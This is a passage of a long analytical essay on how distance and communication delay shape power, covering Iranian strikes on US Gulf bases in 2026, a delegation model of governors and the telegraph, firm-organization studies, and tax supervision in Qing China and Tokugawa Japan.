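The US attack on Iran in June 2025 is one of the strongest examples supporting the view that distance no longer protects anyone. Seven B-2 bombers flew about 11,000 km from Missouri and dropped 14 very large bombs on two nuclear sites, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third. The flight took about 18 hours each way, and every bomber returned.

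The raid still needed a lot of support along the way. The Pentagon said more than 125 aircraft took part, including dozens of tankers.

Iran could not strike Missouri, so it fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute in November 2026, notes that Iran signalled the attack in advance and that defences intercepted most of the missiles. But the attack showed that Iran could reach the base.

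Eight months after the raid, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The United States had been able to bomb three sites from Missouri, but a campaign against thousands of targets depended on tankers, radar aircraft and bases much closer to Iran.

### American bases within Iran's range

These bases dated from wars against enemies that couldn't seriously threaten them. *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink* (Abrams) gives the distances from Iran, and *Iran’s Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) describes the early damage.

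| Base | Distance from Iran | Early damage |
|---|---|---|
| Camp Arifjan, Kuwait | 100 km | repeated hits on satellite dishes and antenna covers |
| US naval base, Bahrain | 206 km | loss of two satellite communications terminals |
| Al Udeid Air Base, Qatar | 274 km | damage to an early-warning radar, or its loss |

Iran had no modern air force that could challenge American planes. According to Bremer and Grieco, it used ballistic missiles and cheap drones to attack the ground equipment those planes relied on. Damaging radars and communications left the defenders with less warning, so later missiles and drones were more likely to get through.

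Iran also targeted aircraft that the United States couldn't easily replace. On 13 March an attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia damaged five KC-135 tankers, as Scanlon (2026) reported for Defense News. Another attack on 27 March damaged more tankers and destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a flying radar station and command post. Bremer and Grieco write that the United States had only 16 of these, and that fewer than 60% were fit for missions even before the war. No replacement will be ready before 2028.

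The damage kept growing. AP's October 2026 *Iran's strikes on US bases in Middle East* counted more than 115 strikes through August that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites. Abrams wrote in July that 17 American service members had died and about 500 had been injured, the great majority of them in attacks on bases. AGSI reports a Pentagon estimate of at least $5 billion in damage to the bases, on top of $47.1 billion in other war costs by mid-October. The war had used up half to two thirds of the American stock of some interceptor missiles, which could take at least five years to replace.

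Commanders could leave the tankers within range of further attacks or move them back. Bremer and Grieco explain that a tanker at a more distant base burns more fuel on the way, so it has less to give to other aircraft. It can also make fewer trips. Suppose a tanker takes off with 90 tonnes of fuel, burns 5 tonnes an hour and flies at 800 km/h. It spends two hours refuelling other planes on each trip and three hours on the ground between trips.

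| Distance from base to refuelling area | Hours in the air | Fuel delivered per trip | Trips per day | Fuel delivered per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 3 | 75 tonnes | 4 | 300 tonnes |
| 2,800 km | 9 | 45 tonnes | 2 | 90 tonnes |

In this example, the move cuts the daily supply of fuel by 70%. The problem is the same as with the porter who eats the army's food on the way. The move also weakens the case for forward bases in Boulding's model. In the earlier example, moving A's forward base from 1,000 km to 3,000 km from B would cut the force's strength on arrival from 70 to 50, too little to beat B.

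Two officials in the region told AP that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Gulf, including aircraft and air defence systems. AGSI reports that ships which would have used Bahrain went instead to Diego Garcia, more than 3,200 km away in the Indian Ocean.

### Whether forward bases are still worth having

Brookings concludes that Iran made American power projection more expensive but didn't prevent it. The United States badly damaged Iran's conventional forces, and American missile defences worked well, though at a high cost. But the United States was reluctant to send destroyers into the Gulf, and it chose not to reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force after Iran closed it. A threat to ships can therefore keep them away even if none sinks. Brookings wants the United States to spread out and harden its bases and to buy more submarines, which can strike from a distance without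 a base or an aircraft carrier nearby.

According to a more sceptical commentary from the Cato Institute, Iran had "the power of proximity" because the war took place in its own neighbourhood. Even after heavy losses, Iran could keep hitting nearby bases and holding up shipping, which helped bring the United States to negotiations. On this view, bases that can't support American wars in the region may not be worth keeping.

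One argument that distance still matters is that long-range weapons are expensive. Without nearby bases, the United States would have to rely more on aircraft carriers, long-distance bombers and missiles that cost 26 times as much as a guided bomb. Abrams would keep bases in the region but move them west, perhaps to Israel, which is about 1,800 km from Iran. That would give people more time to take shelter, though he concedes that Iran could still hit the bases. Two Americans had just died in Jordan, one of the places the United States had turned to.

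Deptula and Matisek (2026), in *Missiles Aren't Strategy*, object to predictions that count an attacker's missiles and assume that the defender will not respond. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran's launchers and command posts, and Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by more than 80% after four days. Defenders can also repair damaged bases. American planners aim to repair about 120 runway craters in roughly six and a half hours. Russia has attacked Ukraine's airfields since 2022 without permanently closing any of them.

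The drop in Iranian attacks is good evidence that a distant power can fight back against missiles, but it didn't make the bases safe. Iran damaged the five tankers and destroyed the E-3 after most of the drop, and AP found that Iran was still hitting bases in late July. A handful of accurate weapons is enough to cause such losses when valuable targets are few and sit in the open.

Ukraine's example is also hard to apply to the defense of distant bases, because Ukraine is fighting at home and can move its planes around its own country. Abroad, the United States can use only the bases that other governments allow, and Bremer and Grieco note that Gulf states had restricted attacks on Iran from their territory before the war began. Better shelters might help. Trevithick (2026), in *Hardened Shelters Critical To Survival Of USAF's Tanker Fleet*, reports on a study which found that access to better-protected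 airfields matters at least as much as buying more tankers.

### Who benefits more from long-range weapons

Wohlstetter expected new weapons to widen the gap between large and small powers. He calculated that about 20 Soviet launchers, each with ten warheads, could destroy the first two generations of France's nuclear force with 90% confidence. Those launchers made up only about 2% of the Soviet strategic force. He also thought only the largest countries would be able to afford worldwide satellite reconnaissance.

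This looks less convincing now. Companies sell satellite images, and drones are cheap enough for a middling power to buy or build in large numbers. Bremer and Grieco argue that someone with regular access to such images could watch the runway at Prince Sultan and learn when the tankers were there. Defending against drones can cost far more than sending them. Deptula and Matisek mention cases in which defenders fired eight Patriot missiles, which cost several million dollars each, at a single drone.

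The defender's other advantage is that short-range weapons are enough. Iran's weapons needed a range of only a few hundred kilometres to hit the bases in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, and Iran only had to make the bases too dangerous or expensive to use normally, not occupy them. To control Iran, the United States would have had to keep forces operating nearby for years.

Long-range weapons helped the United States punish Iran without much danger to American cities. Iran could make nearby American bases much less useful, but it couldn't stop the bombing. Brookings notes that Iran lost almost all its senior leaders in the first days of the war, yet could still organize a coordinated campaign. So the United States could do enormous damage from outside Iran, but this didn't give it control of the country.

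A stronger defender would have a larger advantage. Deptula and Matisek put China's stock of medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles at about 1,800, while the United States has about 20 major air bases in the region. The closest major American base to Taiwan, on Okinawa, is about 600 km away. Guam is more than 2,400 km away, and most American fighters can fly only about 800 to 1,450 km from base and return without refuelling. New Chinese missiles can also reach Alaska, Hawaii and the American west coast, so bases there might not be safe either.

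We can't infer directly from these wars how a single world power would fare, because each local defender could seek outside help. Deptula and Matisek report that Iran used Chinese satellite data in 2025, and Brookings says that China enabled Iranian attacks in 2026. A power that already controlled the rest of the world could cut off that kind of help. It also wouldn't have to save interceptors for a war with another great power. But it would have many more bases to protect, and rebels with drones could live close to them.

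## How slow messages force rulers to delegate, and what the telegraph changed

Troops in a distant province are of limited use to a ruler who learns months late what is happening there. In the early nineteenth century, a letter from London to India went by sailing ship round Africa and could take about six months. After a submarine cable linked Britain to Bombay in 1870, a telegram could arrive within hours. According to *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*, message times between London and Tokyo also fell from months to hours when the network reached Japan.

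*Communication delay* is the time a message takes to pass between the centre and the place it concerns. When the delay is long, rulers have to *delegate*, leaving decisions to someone on the spot.

### A model of delay and delegation

Suppose a ruler wants to keep the garrison of a distant province at the right size, which changes from day to day as threats come and go. Each day's change is random and independent of the others, with an average of zero and a variance of *v*. The variances of independent changes add up, so the total change after *t* days has a variance of *t* × *v*.

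A report takes *d* days to reach the capital, and the order takes *d* days to come back. When the order arrives, it fits the conditions of 2*d* days ago, so its expected squared error is:

centre's error = 2*dv*

The governor knows the right size today but always wants *k* soldiers too many, perhaps because a bigger command brings more prestige. This bias is the governor's only source of error:

governor's error = *k*²

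The ruler should delegate when 2*dv* is greater than *k*².

For example, let *v* be 100, so the right size typically changes by about 10 soldiers a day, and suppose the governor wants 100 soldiers too many. The typical error in the table is the square root of the expected squared error.

| One-way message time | Age of the news behind the order | Typical error of the centre's order | Better decision-maker |
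|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 360 days | 190 soldiers | governor |
| 60 days | 120 days | 110 soldiers | governor |
| 50 days | 100 days | 100 soldiers | no difference |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 soldiers | ruler |

When messages take a six-month voyage, the ruler should delegate to any governor whose bias is less than 190 soldiers. A one-hour telegram lowers that threshold to three soldiers, above which the ruler should decide from the capital.

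Faster messages don't always change who decides. If better ships cut the voyage from 180 days to 60, the ruler should still delegate to this governor, because central orders are better only when messages take less than 50 days.

In the model, delay alone can also raise the ruler's expected loss only up to a limit. The loss rises with distance until the message time reaches 50 days. Beyond that the ruler delegates, and the loss stays at *k*² however long the voyage is. But the loss can keep rising if governors become more self-serving the longer they go unsupervised.

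The model assumes that the right garrison size drifts over time. If it instead fluctuates around a stable average, old news does less harm, and the ruler can simply fix the garrison at that average. The model also assumes that the governor reports honestly and obeys orders. If the governor's reports exaggerate the need by 100 soldiers and the ruler believes them, the centre's error becomes 2*dv* + *k*². This is worse than the governor's own error at any message speed, so even with a telegraph, a ruler who relies only on the governor's reports can't make better decisions than the governor.

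### Officials who took territory without orders

*Inadvertent Expansion* (Anderson, 2025) studies cases in which soldiers, officials, traders and explorers took foreign territory for their country without permission from the capital. In 1850 the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin, in the Far East, for Russia. A message from St Petersburg and its reply took at least five months. In 1852 Commodore George Lambert, acting on his own initiative, set off a war that ended in the British conquest of lower Burma, where a message from London and its reply took about four months. Britain's colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, complained about an official in southern Africa: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Shortly afterwards, in 1879, the official conquered the Zulu kingdom without authorization.

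Anderson explains these cases as a principal-agent problem. Leaders in the capital had to think about other great powers, the budget and domestic politics, and they usually preferred caution. People on the frontier had narrower responsibilities and felt local threats and opportunities more strongly. Some also wanted promotion or glory. They could slant their reports to make action seem necessary, and could ignore orders. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French commander in Algeria, recommended burning instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them.

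The usual remedies for a principal-agent problem worked poorly. Empires had too many remote and unpopular posts to vet every candidate carefully. Leaders could threaten to punish disobedience, but politicians and the public often sided with officials who had conquered territory against orders. Close monitoring was almost impossible when reports took months.

A territory was hard to give up once someone had taken it. The country had already spent money and lost lives on the conquest, and a withdrawal could look like weakness. Tsar Nicholas I kept the Amur basin, remarking that where the Russian flag had once been raised, it must never be lowered. Some agents planned for this reluctance to withdraw. Cecil Rhodes recruited young men from influential families for his expedition to what became Rhodesia, so that the British government would be under more pressure to rescue them if something went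 wrong.

Leaders were less willing to accept a conquest that might lead to war with a strong opponent. A French officer, François Garnier, seized Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, in 1873, but French leaders gave it back because they worried about how Germany and Britain would react. When Henri Rivière took Tonkin without authorization about a decade later, French leaders expected less trouble and kept it, but France ended up at war with China.

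An unauthorized conquest can commit the ruler to decades of extra spending, which the simple model leaves out because its biased governor makes the same bounded error every day. Weak control also sometimes made empires larger, because officials whom the capital couldn't restrain kept adding territory.

### How often it happened, with and without a telegraph

Anderson collected 258 cases of territorial expansion by great powers from 1816 to 2014 and could classify 251 of them. He counted a case as unauthorized if one primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that nobody in the top leadership had approved it beforehand. By this standard, 55 of the 251 cases, or 22%, were unauthorized. Britain had 20 of them, France 19, Russia 7, Germany and Japan 4 each, and the United States 1. The true number may be higher, because governments had reason to hide such embarrassments.

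He then checked whether each territory had a station connected to the global telegraph network when the great power acquired it.

| Territory when acquired | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No telegraph station | 75 | 45 | 38% |
| Telegraph station | 121 | 10 | 8% |

Telegraph lines spread while states were modernizing, so much of this gap could have come from other changes. Anderson controlled for the year, the distance from the capital, whether a wider war was under way, and the great power's institutions and strength. A telegraph station was still associated with a 23-percentage-point lower chance that an acquisition was unauthorized, while distance in kilometres had no detectable effect. Unauthorized acquisitions were farther from the capital on average (about 7,000 km, compared with 5,500 km), but message time seems to explain this better than distance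 does.

This is good evidence that slow messages weakened control, though the data measure the share of successful acquisitions that were unauthorized, not how often officials disobeyed. That share would also fall if governments ordered more conquests themselves, as they did during the scramble for Africa. The data also leave out conquests that the capital rejected. The telegraph might have made rejection easier by bringing the news before the conqueror had finished.

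Ten unauthorized acquisitions happened despite a telegraph connection. The most important was Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which its Kwantung Army began in 1931. Tokyo could send messages quickly, so *d* in the model was tiny, but the army (the model's agent) could refuse to obey because civilian leaders didn't have enough authority over it. The crisis brought down one prime minister, and an assassin later killed his successor.

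Manchuria is also the last case Anderson found among the great powers. He attributes the lack of later cases to better communications and stronger civilian control of armed forces, though great powers have made few conquests since 1945. Weaker states have had more trouble controlling their soldiers. He cites Dan Altman and Melissa Lee's data, which suggest that about one in five attempted conquests since 1950 may have involved soldiers acting without orders from civilian leaders. In 1983, for instance, Nigerian forces seized islands in Lake Chad from Chad against the Nigerian president's orders.

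Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, led 52 lightly armed volunteers into eastern Ukraine in April 2014 and helped start the war in the Donbas. Whether the Kremlin approved is disputed, but several writers believe he acted without its approval. If they are right, one man could draw Russia into a war it hadn't yet chosen, even in an age of mobile phones and the internet.

### What happened to ambassadors

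Ambassadors had similar freedom before the telegraph. A government that needed weeks or months to answer a question had to let its ambassador negotiate, and sometimes make policy. In *Under the Wire*, a history of the telegraph in diplomacy, Nickles (2003) found that the telegraph helped centralize decisions in foreign ministries. Ministers could send instructions more often and ask for more reports.

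Some diplomats thought the telegraph made their colleagues passive. Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador to Vienna, complained of a "telegraphic demoralisation" among people who had once acted for themselves and were now content to sit at the end of the wire, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. Edmund Hammond, the Foreign Office's senior official from 1854 to 1873, thought the telegraph put everyone in a hurry and tempted officials at headquarters to give quick answers to questions that needed thought.

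The telegraph also made more work for diplomats and their clerks. According to Steury's review of *Under the Wire* (2004), clerks had to encode and then encipher each outgoing telegram, and decipher and then decode each incoming one. Diplomacy had once left time for other pursuits, but now it was more than a full-time job.

Telegrams were also expensive. In November 1866, soon after a lasting cable first crossed the Atlantic, US Secretary of State William Seward sent his first coded message to France by wire. It cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary and about $25 for each of the 780 words in the message before encoding. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1866* (2024) reports that the coded version had 1,237 groups of numbers plus 88 symbols spelled out. It took more than six hours to send and contained over 35 transmission errors.

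Telegrams later became cheaper, but not enough for people to stop rationing them. On 13 July 1914 Frank Mallett, an American consular official in Budapest, warned Washington that war might be coming. His superiors had told him to be frugal, so he sent a letter instead of a telegram. It arrived two weeks later, on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

Enemies could also intercept orders sent by telegraph. In 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, telegraphed an instruction to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain had cut Germany's undersea cables, so the message travelled over lines that the British controlled and read. The German embassy received a garbled copy that it struggled to decipher. The British passed the message to Washington, and its publication helped turn American opinion towards war.

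Historians disagree about how much independence ambassadors lost. Publishers Weekly's review of Nickles's *Under the Wire* notes that he concluded the telegraph didn't always take away their autonomy. Steury suggests that the new limits may have been more annoying than real, since governments still hesitated to ignore a senior ambassador's advice. Trains and steamships were also making letters faster, which narrowed the telegraph's advantage.

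Slow messages gave officials freedom, but whether they used it must also have depended on the kind of person in the job and what that person stood to gain. Jacobs, in *Rogue Diplomats*, argues that American envoys habitually disobeyed, while British, French, German, Japanese and Russian ones almost never did. Yet Britain and France account for 39 of the 55 unauthorized acquisitions Anderson counts, so these two governments had obedient diplomats but disobedient frontier officials.

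### A crisis that moved slowly

Having to wait may improve a government's decision, because governments can be angry, frightened or badly informed at the start of a crisis. The simple model treats delay as pure loss because it assumes the ruler's judgement is as good on the first day as on the thirtieth.

The standard example is the *Trent* affair of 1861, during the American Civil War. Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy, acting without orders, stopped the *Trent*, a British mail ship, and seized two Confederate envoys bound for Europe. Crowds in the North celebrated, and many people in Britain wanted war.

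During the *Trent* affair, no working telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *The Trent Affair* says that letters could take four weeks or more, and that Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, didn't learn of the envoys' seizure until the *Trent* reached England in late November. Britain then had to send its demands to Washington and wait for an answer. The United States eventually released the envoys.

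The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers Trent Affair* gives the slow news as one reason the crisis passed, because public anger had cooled by the time the British government had its answer. But it gives more weight to the realization by leaders on both sides that a war would cost too much. Prince Albert had also softened the British demands before they were sent. The Journal of the Civil War Era's *Lessons in Diplomacy* (2017) describes the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, as extremely cautious in the 1860s after his experience of the Crimean War, so his government might have kept the peace even with a telegraph.

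Slow communication had also helped cause the crisis, because Wilkes couldn't ask Washington what to do. A telegraph there might have prevented the seizure.

The outbreak of the First World War is often cited as the counterpart to this story, because telegrams supposedly made the crisis move too fast. Steury doubts that speed was to blame. Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum, which was plenty of time for reflection. A government that receives a message quickly can also wait before answering, although rivals and the public may not let it.

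### Which technologies move decisions up or down a firm

Companies provide a better test of the link between messages and delegation, because researchers can compare thousands of them. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between two effects of computers, which make it easier both to ask someone else and to find something out yourself.

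Their theory treats a hierarchy as a way to save on training. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass unusual ones up to a manager. A firm can train its workers to handle more problems themselves, or it can let them ask more often and pay for the manager's time. If asking becomes cheaper, workers ask more and managers make more of the decisions. If finding things out becomes cheaper, workers can solve more problems themselves.

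The number of workers each manager can help depends on how long a question takes and how often workers ask:

workers per manager = manager's working time ÷ (time per question × questions per worker)

Suppose each worker asks a manager two questions a day, and each question takes 12 minutes to answer. In an eight-hour day, the manager can help 20 workers. A better phone system cuts the time per question to 4 minutes, but workers now ask six questions a day. Each worker still uses 24 minutes of the manager's time, so the manager can still help only 20. Faster communication has centralized decisions without letting the manager supervise more people. This is why the theory makes no firm prediction about how it affects the span of control.

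Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They asked who made decisions about investment, hiring, new products and marketing, and how much freedom factory workers had over their own tasks. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which gives them data from across the company. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both technologies were associated with wider spans of control. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with data networks, which make communication easier.

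Most of these results are correlations, and a firm might install a network because it already wants to centralize. To deal with this, the researchers used differences that individual firms didn't choose. The planning software spread from the birthplace of its leading maker, the German company SAP, so nearby firms were more likely to have it. National regulation also made telecommunications more expensive in some countries than in others. The results held up, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

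The telegraph was almost purely a communication technology in this sense. It let a governor ask London for instructions but did little to help the governor decide alone. The theory would therefore predict the centralization that Nickles found. A technology that also brought expert knowledge to the frontier could favor delegation instead.

### What headquarters still learned by visiting

By the late twentieth century, an American company could reach any of its factories immediately by telephone. If headquarters could learn everything it needed to know from calls and written reports, the travel time to a factory shouldn't have mattered.

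*Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2011) found that travel time between headquarters and plants did matter. It used data on American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 2005 to examine what happened when a new airline route shortened the trip from headquarters. In 1986, for example, Northwest Airlines began direct flights between Boston and Memphis, a trip that had previously required changing planes in Atlanta. The new route made it easier for Boston companies to visit their Memphis plants, but changed nothing for Memphis plants with headquarters elsewhere.

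At plants with a faster connection, investment rose by 8% to 9% and productivity by 1.3% to 1.4%. The effects were significant only when the new route saved at least two hours on a round trip. They appeared at least six months after the route opened, so they probably weren't due to a boom that had already attracted the airline. Giroud also compared plants in the same area and plants of the same firm, which rules out many other explanations.

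This is stronger causal evidence than Anderson could get from the history of empires, although it measures the results of supervision and not who made the decisions. It suggests that some of what managers at headquarters want to know is hard to learn by telephone. The effect was larger in the earlier years of the data, before companies had email and video calls, so technology seems to have replaced some visits.

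Closer supervision doesn't always help the place being supervised. In *Connectivity and Misallocation in Multi-Unit Firms*, Chauvin, Chauvin and Chaves (2025) studied 3,938 Brazilian firms. When a branch gained a direct flight to its headquarters, its chance of surviving the next year fell by 12.6 percentage points, from an average of about 95%. Branches that survived employed 7.5% fewer production and service workers.

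They offer two explanations. Managers of remote branches may hire too many people because they enjoy running a larger operation, and headquarters can stop this once it can visit easily. This is the same problem as the governor with the oversized garrison. A direct flight can also make a nearby branch unnecessary, because headquarters can then serve the branch's customers itself. The job losses were larger at distant branches and the closures were more common at nearby ones, which fits both explanations.

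### When attention becomes the limit

In both the American and the Brazilian study, easier travel had stronger effects where headquarters was short of managers' time. Chauvin and colleagues also cite earlier American research which found that employment rose at plants with better connections but fell at the same firms' other plants, leaving total employment about the same. A new flight changed where a company's workers and executives went without increasing their number.

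The garrison model can include this limit. Suppose the ruler governs *n* provinces and can review *r* of them a day. Each province gets a new order every *n* ÷ *r* days. An order is already 2*d* days out of date when it arrives, and it gets older until the next one replaces it. Its average squared error is:

centre's error = *v* × (2*d* + *n* ÷ 2*r*)

A ruler who has one-hour telegrams and can review one province a day should command 20 provinces directly. The orders are about 10 days out of date on average, and the typical error is about 32 soldiers, far below the governors' bias of 100. With 300 provinces, the average order is 150 days out of date and the typical error rises to 122 soldiers, so the ruler should delegate again, although messages still take only an hour. Making the telegraph instantaneous would cut only two hours from the 150 days.

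| Provinces | Message time | Average age of the news behind an order | Better decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 days | 370 days | governors |
| 20 | 1 hour | 10 days | ruler |
| 300 | 1 hour | 150 days | governors |

In this example, central control stops being worthwhile at about 200 provinces, however far away they are. Fast messages remove most of the difficulty of governing at a distance, but rulers still have many places to watch. Faster messages can even add to that work if officials start asking about things they used to settle themselves, as the workers with the new phone system did.

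The ruler can raise this limit by leaving routine matters to governors and looking only at unusual ones. If one province in ten needs attention at any time, the same ruler might oversee up to ten times as many. But someone has to decide what counts as unusual, and a governor who is planning an unauthorized conquest has a strong reason to report that nothing is happening. The ruler could also raise *r* by hiring more people to read reports and check them against other sources, but the new staff are agents too, and they have their own biases and need supervision.

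## Taxing and supervising officials in large empires

Governors and magistrates usually collect taxes, so a ruler who can't watch them closely loses money as well as control. In *Size and dynastic decline*, the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng (2014) suggests that this is one reason China became weaker in the nineteenth century under the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644 to 1911. The Qing emperors had almost no formal limits on their power, yet they collected very little tax. Sng thinks this was because the country was too large for them to supervise their tax collectors.

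### Why the ruler of a large country keeps taxes low

About 1,500 county magistrates collected most of the Qing state's revenue. The court knew what each county owed but not what each household paid, so magistrates could overcharge people and keep the difference. One method was to demand copper coins instead of grain, at more than the grain's market price. In the 1840s the scholar Feng Guifen reported that some people paid up to 16,000 coins for each measure of rice they owed, when the market price was under 3,000.

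A 2011 draft of Sng's *Size and Dynastic Decline* modelled this as a game between a ruler, tax officials and peasants. Sng and Moriguchi's *Asia's little divergence* (2014) extended the model to compare countries of different sizes. In the 2014 version, the ruler first sets a tax rate, *t*, and each official then adds an illegal surcharge, *s*. The peasants revolt if *t* + *s* exceeds a limit, *r*.

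The officials ignore the danger of revolt, because they will soon move to other posts and can't control what their colleagues take. The ruler hopes to leave the throne to an heir and can't ignore it. To discourage overcharging, the ruler audits some regions and punishes any official whom the auditors catch. If auditors catch a surcharge of *s* with probability *s*², the official's expected gain is:

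gain = *s* × *Y* − *a* × *s*² × *X*

The official does best by choosing *s* = *Y* ÷ (2*aX*), where *Y* is the district's output, *a* is the chance of an audit and *X* is the size of the punishment. The ruler expects this and sets the tax at *r* − *s*, the highest rate that won't cause a revolt.

Size matters because a ruler with more regions can audit a smaller share of them. Suppose that peasants revolt if they must pay more than 40% of their output, and that the punishment is as bad for the official as losing ten times the district's initial output.

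| Domain | Chance of audit | District's output | Official's surcharge | Ruler's tax rate | Ruler's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 1.0 | 10% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Small | 50% | 1.3 | 13% | 27% | 0.35 |
| Large | 20% | 1.0 | 25% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Large | 20% | 1.3 | 32.5% | 7.5% | 0.10 |

The peasants pay 40% in every case, but in the large domain most of it goes to officials. When output rises by 30%, the ruler of the small domain collects more, while the ruler of the large one collects a third less. Officials have more to gain from overcharging in a richer district, and the punishment hasn't changed.

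The last result would disappear if the ruler raised the punishment in line with output. Sng answers that audits sometimes find honest officials guilty, so very harsh punishments would drive honest people out of government. Paying officials more to deter theft is also expensive. In Sng's example, an official could steal $1,000 with a 20% chance of getting caught. If the only penalty is losing the money and the salary, the salary has to be over $4,000 for the official to be better off staying honest.

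A low tax rate also makes hiring officials less worthwhile, since each one brings in less revenue. The model therefore predicts that a large country will have low official taxes, few officials and a lot of corruption.

### Taxes and distance in Qing China

Sng found that in 1820, Chinese prefectures farther from Beijing paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even after he allowed for population density. The pattern for counties remained when he left out prefectures more than 2,000 km from the capital.

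Earlier dynasties might have created this pattern for reasons unrelated to supervision from Beijing. To test this, Sng measured distance from two former capitals, Kaifeng and Nanjing, and found no comparable effect. This makes the result more convincing, though it doesn't show directly that distant officials stole more.

Another comparison covers roughly the same territory at two dates. In the sixth century, three states shared China and together had about 2,300 counties. Less than fifty years later, a single dynasty ruled the reunified country with 1,255. Its ruler apparently found it worthwhile to keep far fewer local offices than the earlier states had.

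The Qing state also became poorer as its population grew. China had fewer than 150 million people in 1650 and more than 400 million in 1850. Sng estimates that tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population in 1685, 5.4% in 1753 and only 2.3% in 1848. The decline began well before the Opium War of 1839–42 and the great rebellions.

This is weaker evidence than the pattern across prefectures because the Qing set the land tax as a fixed amount of silver per plot. Rising prices would have reduced its value even if every official had been honest. Sng points out that the court didn't recover the lost value when prices later fell. It cancelled part of the tax instead, including about 14% of the land tax in both 1812 and 1848.

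Estimates of corruption are very large but uncertain. According to one historian's figures, a typical magistrate in the early nineteenth century took about 30,000 taels of silver a year on top of official pay (a tael was about 37 grams). At that rate, the 1,500 magistrates would have taken 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the treasury.

### China and Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1600–1868) is a useful comparison with China because it had similar farming, a similar administrative tradition and a long period of peace. The shogun directly ruled only about 15% of Japan's farmland, and local lords governed most of the rest. The main part of China was almost 90 times as large as the shogun's own domain. The shogun had 40 to 50 magistrates, who reported straight to his cabinet.

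The shogun and the Chinese emperor both let subjects report bad officials by petition. The shogun's government investigated every petition. Two Chinese emperors encouraged petitions early in their reigns but soon changed their minds because so many arrived.

Sng and Moriguchi estimated how much each state collected. Their earlier working paper, *Taxation and Public Goods Provision in China and Japan before 1850* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2012), adds figures for spending, which the table converts from traditional units into litres of rice.

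| | Qing China | Shogun's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tax as a share of income, late 1830s | at most 2% | more than 15% |
| Spending per head | 12 litres (1766) | 53 litres (1730) |
| Emergency grain per head, 1751 | 12 litres | 7 litres |
| Emergency grain per head, 1843 | 5 litres | 8 litres |

Between 1650 and 1850, the shogun's land tax alone raised 1.7 to 6 times as much per head as all Qing taxes combined. Some smaller Japanese domains taxed even more heavily. The lord of Aizu took 50–55% of the harvest, compared with an average of 34% in the shogun's domain. Corruption also seems to have been milder in Japan. A magistrate in the 1790s estimated that bribes and entertainment for officials cost villagers about 1% of output.

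The comparison fits the model well, but it involves only two countries, and size wasn't the only difference between them. Japanese lords taxed whole villages, whose households were jointly responsible for paying, so officials had fewer chances to cheat individual peasants. China had once used a similar system, but it broke down when people migrated to the frontier.

The emperor still gained from ruling a large country. China had 53 times as many people as the shogun's domain, and its government spent 12 times as much. A ruler who cares about total revenue would prefer the larger domain, even if each subject contributes much less.

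### Were low taxes the emperor's choice?

In *The Paradox of Power*, Ma and Rubin (2018) offer a different explanation for low taxes. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise not to confiscate an official's salary, so a high salary is worth little to the official. The ruler can instead pay a low salary, ask for little tax and avoid monitoring closely what the official takes. In their model, such a ruler may choose not to monitor officials even when monitoring is free.

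The Yongzheng emperor (1723–35) legalized some surcharges and used the money for local government and better pay. Under his successor, higher levels of government increasingly diverted this money from the magistrates to other uses, often when the state was short of funds. Magistrates went back to illegal fees, and many resisted pay rises because hidden income was safer.

In Sng's model, cheaper audits let the ruler collect more, but in Ma and Rubin's they may change nothing unless the ruler's promises also become believable. Sng found that taxes were lower far from Beijing, which favours his theory because the emperor could confiscate property everywhere. But distance alone does not easily explain why Yongzheng's reform failed, and both poor supervision and the ruler's lack of credibility may have kept taxes down.

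The earlier Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) shows that a large country's taxes didn't have to be low. *The Collapse of China's Fiscal State* puts Northern Song revenue at about 29 grams of silver per head, comparable to England's in the 1650s. The state was smaller than the Qing but still had perhaps 100 million people, and its communications were no better.

### How few officials Rome and China had

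The ratio of officials to people in the Roman Empire depends heavily on which officials historians count. The historian Keith Hopkins estimated in 1980 that the empire in the second century had one senior administrator for every 350,000 to 400,000 people in the provinces, which makes Rome look far less governed than China. A. H. M. Jones put the number of salaried officials in the later Roman Empire at a little over 30,000, or about one for every 2,000 people if the population was 60 million.

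| State | Officials counted | People per official |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, second century | senior administrators | 350,000–400,000 |
| Rome, around 400 | all salaried officials | about 2,000 |
| Qing China, 1850 | county magistrates | nearly 300,000 |
| Qing China, 1750 | all civilian officials | 11,250 |
| Shogun's domain | magistrates | 50,000–100,000 |
| England, sixteenth century | royal officials | 4,000 |

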